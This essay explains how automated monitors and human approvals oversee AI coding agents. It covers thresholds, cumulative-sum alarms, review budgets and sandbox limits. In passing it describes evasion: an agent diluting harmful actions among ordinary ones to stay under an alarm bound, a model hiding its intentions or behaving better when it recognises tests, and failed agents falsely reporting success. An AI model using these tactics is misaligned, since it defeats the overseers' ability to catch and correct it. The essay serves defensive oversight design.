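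A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time, and when it asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time. People seem reluctant to decide in advance, so rules may not replace approvals as well as designers hope.

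Approvals also use the user's knowledge of what they meant, which an automated check lacks. In nearly all the cases where checkers wrongly allowed an action, nobody had written down that it was off limits. The user often knows what is off limits without having said so, and an approval prompt is a chance to ask.

Without a permission prompt, an action often gets no review. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of the active users of its command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Developers who feel swamped by harmless prompts turn prompts off, including the useful ones.

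Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its agent returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Its users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people do engage with a request when it is large, infrequent and readable. Ten such requests a day, at 35 seconds each, would take a reviewer about six minutes.

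## How should automated oversight decide when to step in?

A person can carefully review ten important requests a day, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in that time, so something has to choose which ten the person sees. A monitor is an automated check that scores another system's actions. It can allow an action, block it, hold it while gathering more evidence, or escalate it, which means passing the decision to a person. Like the fire alarm, a monitor decides under uncertainty and needs a stopping rule.

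### When is it worth asking a person?

Suppose a harmful action would take 1,000 minutes to repair, blocking a safe one wastes 20 minutes, and asking a person, who always answers correctly, takes 5 minutes. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected loss in minutes is 1,000p for allowing it, 20 × (1 − p) for blocking it, and 5 for asking. The monitor should therefore allow the action when p is below 0.5%, block it when p is above 75%, and ask in between.

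Muric and Minton (2026) analyse rules with a lower and an upper threshold in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. In their simulations, sending more cases to people barely improves the results beyond a certain point.

How wide the middle range should be depends on the reviewer. The table assumes that the reviewer never refuses a safe request.

| Harmful requests the reviewer catches | Allow below | Ask a person | Block above |
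|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 0.7% to 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 13.6% | 2% | Never | 2% |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. At that rate, the monitor should decide by itself, using the cost-ratio threshold of 2%. With these losses, asking the reviewer can be worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than about a quarter of harmful requests.

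The monitor can also gather more evidence itself. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code first runs a fast yes-or-no filter, then reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5%, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two steps together missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

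Sometimes one quick observation is enough to decide whether to step in. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and shows the monitor the result.

### Adding up weak signs

Some harm shows up only as a pattern across actions. Suppose a warning sign, such as opening a file unrelated to the task, appears in 5% of ordinary actions and 20% of harmful ones. An agent may work normally for hours and then start acting harmfully, for example after reading a web page with hostile instructions, and the monitor doesn't know when this happens. If the monitor judged each action alone and flagged every one with the sign, it would catch the change after five harmful actions on average, but it would also flag 5% of ordinary actions.

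The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, instead keeps a running total of the evidence. An action with the sign adds its log-likelihood ratio, ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, and an action without it adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. Whenever the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero, and when the total reaches a bound h, the test raises an alarm.

Without the floor at zero, ordinary actions could offset later harmful ones. A thousand ordinary actions would bring the total down to about −94, and the agent could then take about 720 harmful actions before the alarm sounded.

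Harmful actions add 0.14 to the total on average, so with h = 6.9 the test detects the harm after about 6.9/0.14, or 50, actions. If the agent is behaving normally, evidence counted from any one starting point has at most a 1 in e^h chance of ever reaching h, for the same reason that Wald's bounds work. False alarms are therefore at least e^h actions apart on average, or about 1,000 for h = 6.9.

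The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 16 actions to the delay. Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can do much better when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that the cumulative-sum test is exactly optimal (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*). Both results assume that the monitor knows how often the sign appears in ordinary and in harmful work.

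The guarantee on false alarms is very cautious in this example. Calculating the test's behaviour directly gives an average gap of about 18,000 actions between false alarms, and a much lower bound would be enough for a gap of 1,000.

| Rule | Ordinary actions between false alarms | Harmful actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every sign | 20 | 5 |
| Alarm at h = 4.15 | About 1,000 | About 26 |
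| Alarm at h = 6.9 | About 18,000 (guaranteed: 1,000) | About 50 |

An operator with enough records of ordinary work should therefore set the bound by simulation, which here would halve the delay.

The test counts actions, not minutes. Many monitors instead discount old evidence over a fixed period of time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that such monitors can fail when an agent works much faster or slower than their designers assumed.

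Alarms of this kind can work on real agents, but not perfectly. *CURA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. During a run, it combines signs such as wasted effort and uncertain reasoning. It caught 42.3% of failing runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and went off in 6.6% of successful ones. The agents' own reports were much less useful, since in 61 of the 64 failed runs that ended with a claim of success, the agent mentioned no obstacle.

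### Why an irreversible action needs its own check

Detecting harm after 50 actions is too late if the first one deleted a database. One action adds at most 1.39 to the total, so no single action can raise it from zero to 6.9. The test suits harm that builds up through many small, reversible steps. An irreversible action needs a decision before it runs, based on its own probability of harm and its own cost-ratio threshold.

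A careful attacker can also stay below the bound. The total drifts back toward zero unless the sign appears in more than 11% of actions. A hijacked agent that mixes two ordinary actions with each harmful one shows the sign only 10% of the time, so it will rarely set off the alarm.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) derives a limit for a similar alarm when an attacker adapts to it. Before the alarm sounds, the attacker can cause at most about √(HL/2) unsafe events beyond what the tolerated rate allows, where H is the number of tasks and L is the bound on the evidence. For 1,000 tasks and a bound of 6.9, that is about 59 extra unsafe events. A company could accept that many misfiled invoices, but the limit is too high for leaked customer records.

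### How to spend an hour of attention

Suppose a person has one hour to review 500 actions, five of which are harmful. They could spend about 7 seconds on each action, or 6 minutes on each of the ten that the monitor rates most suspicious.

Suppose a reviewer catches 15% of harmful actions when spending 7 seconds on each, about the rate of Anthropic's testers, and 75% when spending 6 minutes on each, about the rate of the best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The result then depends on how many of the five harmful actions the monitor ranks in its top ten.

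| Harmful actions in the top ten | Caught by reviewing the top ten | Caught by spreading the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Spending the whole hour on the monitor's top ten actions is better if they include at least two of the five harmful ones. If they include none, the reviewer spends the hour carefully reading harmless actions. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) makes the same point about a fast model that screens work for a slower one, since errors the fast model releases never reach the slower one.

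Ten actions may also be too few to review in an hour. The reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about half a minute per request, and nothing suggests that they would have done much better with six minutes. At 36 seconds each, a reviewer can check 100 actions in the hour. Suppose the top ten include three of the five harmful actions and the top hundred include all five. A reviewer who catches 75% of the harmful actions they see would then catch 3.75 on average by reviewing the hundred, compared with 2.25 by reviewing the ten.

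Targeting reviews can't make up for unlimited growth in the agents' output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people's capacity to review doesn't grow just because agents produce more. If 50 of 5,000 actions are harmful, a perfect monitor could fill the top ten with harmful actions and the reviewer would still catch only 7.5 of the 50 on average.

The monitor may also miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this with a ratio: the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes divided by its miss rate on mistakes that someone planted independently. If 1% of actions are harmful and the monitor misses 10% of planted mistakes, a ratio of 1 would let through one harmful action in every 1,000 actions, and a ratio of 4 would let through four. Ghanem expects high ratios when the agent and the monitor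 come from the same family of models, but presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured the ratio across building, defending and testing software.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review AI agents need when their stated confidence is used to select which answers a person checks. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. A policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The team used half of the cases to choose each threshold, picking the one that reached a target accuracy with the least review, and tested it on the other half.

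Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was the better guide, as it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. By calculation, about 84% of the answers that Sonnet 5 did not send to review were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. With the same safety margin, random review would have had to cover nearly half of the cases for either system.

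The team assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of having clinicians review cases. The policy for GPT-5.4 misses the target if reviewers are right less than 80.5% of the time, and the policy for Sonnet 5 misses it below 67.7%. Given how people review agents' actions, 90% may be optimistic.

Comparing models at a single target is also imprecise. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen reported so few distinct confidence levels that the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required.

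### When nobody answers

A monitor that escalates needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes, because agents sometimes wait indefinitely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed a web address from a colleague. It asked the wrong person and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting.

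If the person doesn't reply, the monitor has to either block the action or let it go ahead. The lack of a reply is weak evidence about the action, since the person may be asleep. In the example with 1,000 minutes of repairs, the monitor should let the action go ahead if the probability of harm is below 2% and block it otherwise. If the harm would take 100,000 minutes to repair, the threshold falls to 0.02%, which in practice means blocking nearly everything. If waiting does the damage, as when an intruder is copying a database, going ahead with the shutdown is the better default.

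Blocking an action is less disruptive if the agent can carry on with something else. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the guide to Claude Code's settings, the tool denies an action if the monitor doesn't return a verdict. An optional mode for unattended jobs denies every action that would otherwise need a person's approval, so the job never waits for a response. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent monitor for its coding agent, Codex. This monitor reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

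### Limits agreed in advance

When an agent has to act too quickly to ask a person first, someone can decide beforehand what it may do alone. For example, a security program might have permission to disconnect up to three servers for 30 minutes each, and need a person's approval for anything more. These limits cap the harm from a wrong decision, so the program needs less confidence to act, and the 30 minutes give someone time to review the decision.

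Ghanem lists five criteria for deciding how much software may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how much time there is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an attacker may be involved.

Coding agents use the same idea on a large scale. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit only certain files and has no network access by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, whereas under manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

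Companies also set stricter limits where they need them. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid commands that delete whole folders. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the monitor approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

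A limit set in the software is more reliable than one stated in conversation. Claude Code's monitor follows an instruction such as "don't push", but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always apply.

Limits on single actions don't prevent harm that builds up across actions that each stay within the limits. In OpenAI's sample, 93% of actions never reached the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless, and that catching this requires other kinds of monitoring.

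### When the monitor keeps saying no

When a monitor blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. If the monitor keeps blocking, either the agent is pushing toward something it shouldn't do or the monitor is misjudging the work, and a person should step in either way. Claude Code brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

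If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, independently of each other, three wrong blocks in a row almost never happen, and reaching twenty in total takes about 5,000 reviewed actions. But the rules are slower to detect real trouble. If the agent goes wrong and the monitor starts blocking 20% of its actions at random, Claude Code's rule takes about 75 actions on average to return control, because a single allowed action ends a run of blocks. A cumulative-sum test that treats each block as a warning sign, with its threshold set for at least 5,000 ordinary actions between false alarms, would take about 16.

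However, blocks aren't independent. An agent may retry a blocked command in slightly different forms, and the test would count one misunderstanding several times. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the company's systems. The simple counts are also easier to explain and don't require anyone to estimate how often a misbehaving agent gets blocked.

A hand-back rule works only if someone is there to take over. In Anthropic's earlier description of the monitor, unattended runs end when they reach the limit. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. This loses less work, but an agent can keep trying even after the monitor has blocked it twenty times.

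An intervention also has to repair earlier mistakes. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error from what the agents were working with. Restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the mistake was already part of the plan. A person who takes over after repeated blocks should therefore check the plan as well as the last request.

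### Wrong scores, unrealistic tests and rare harm

An attention budget needs the monitor's scores only to rank cases well, because the reviewer takes the top of the list whatever the scores are. The 0.5% and 2% thresholds, like any confidence threshold, need calibrated probabilities.

The cumulative-sum test has a similar weakness. If the warning sign appears in 12% of one team's ordinary work instead of 5%, the total drifts upward and a bound of 6.9 produces a false alarm about every 200 actions. Separating good runs from bad ones well overall isn't enough either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a study of monitors that did this, but whose first alerts weren't useful at low false-alarm rates.

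Operators usually choose thresholds using test cases, and they may have too few. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds to meet a target exactly on the first half of their cases, but only 46% of those thresholds met it on the second half. Aiming five percentage points higher raised this to 95% but required more review.

Test cases may also differ from real ones in kind. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety partly on synthetic cases because real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or if planted harm is more obvious than real harm, the monitor learns the wrong warning signs. Suppose a warning sign appears in 20% of harmful actions in tests but only 8% in real use. The cumulative total then drifts down during real harm, and the alarm almost never sounds. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary work is plentiful.

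Improvements made on one set of tests can carry over to another. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its monitor, strengthened the monitor against those attacks, and had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version would have caught. But these were invented attacks, and Anthropic cautions that the miss rate on them doesn't apply to real traffic.

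When harm is rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, only one block in 49 is justified. A person who had to review every block would soon stop expecting to find anything. Sending the block back to the agent avoids this, since after a mistaken block the agent usually only has to try again.

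Because harm is rare, the miss rate is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

### Random checks and scheduled audits

A reviewer who sees only what the monitor flags can't learn what it misses. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. Random sampling also helps against an attacker who has learned which actions the monitor overlooks, because the attacker can't predict which of them will be checked.

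Random checks are slow at finding rare harm. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day and spends it checking 90 suspicious actions and 10 random ones from the remaining 410. If one of those 410 is harmful each day, the random checks will pick a harmful action about once every 41 days. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 allowed actions is harmful takes about 300 checks without finding any harm, and showing fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At 36 seconds per check, that is 3 hours and 30 hours, provided the reviewer recognises harm on sight.

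Random checks can therefore expose a monitor that misses a lot, but not one that misses a single disaster a year. To test for such rare misses, an operator has to plant dangerous requests, ideally ones that resemble real incidents, and see whether the monitor stops them.

Other checks should run on a schedule. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, just like one watching a well-behaved agent, so an operator should test it at set times. Thresholds also go out of date without warning. Chatrath and colleagues require a fresh test on new cases whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes materially. Retesting on a schedule as well catches changes that nobody noticed.
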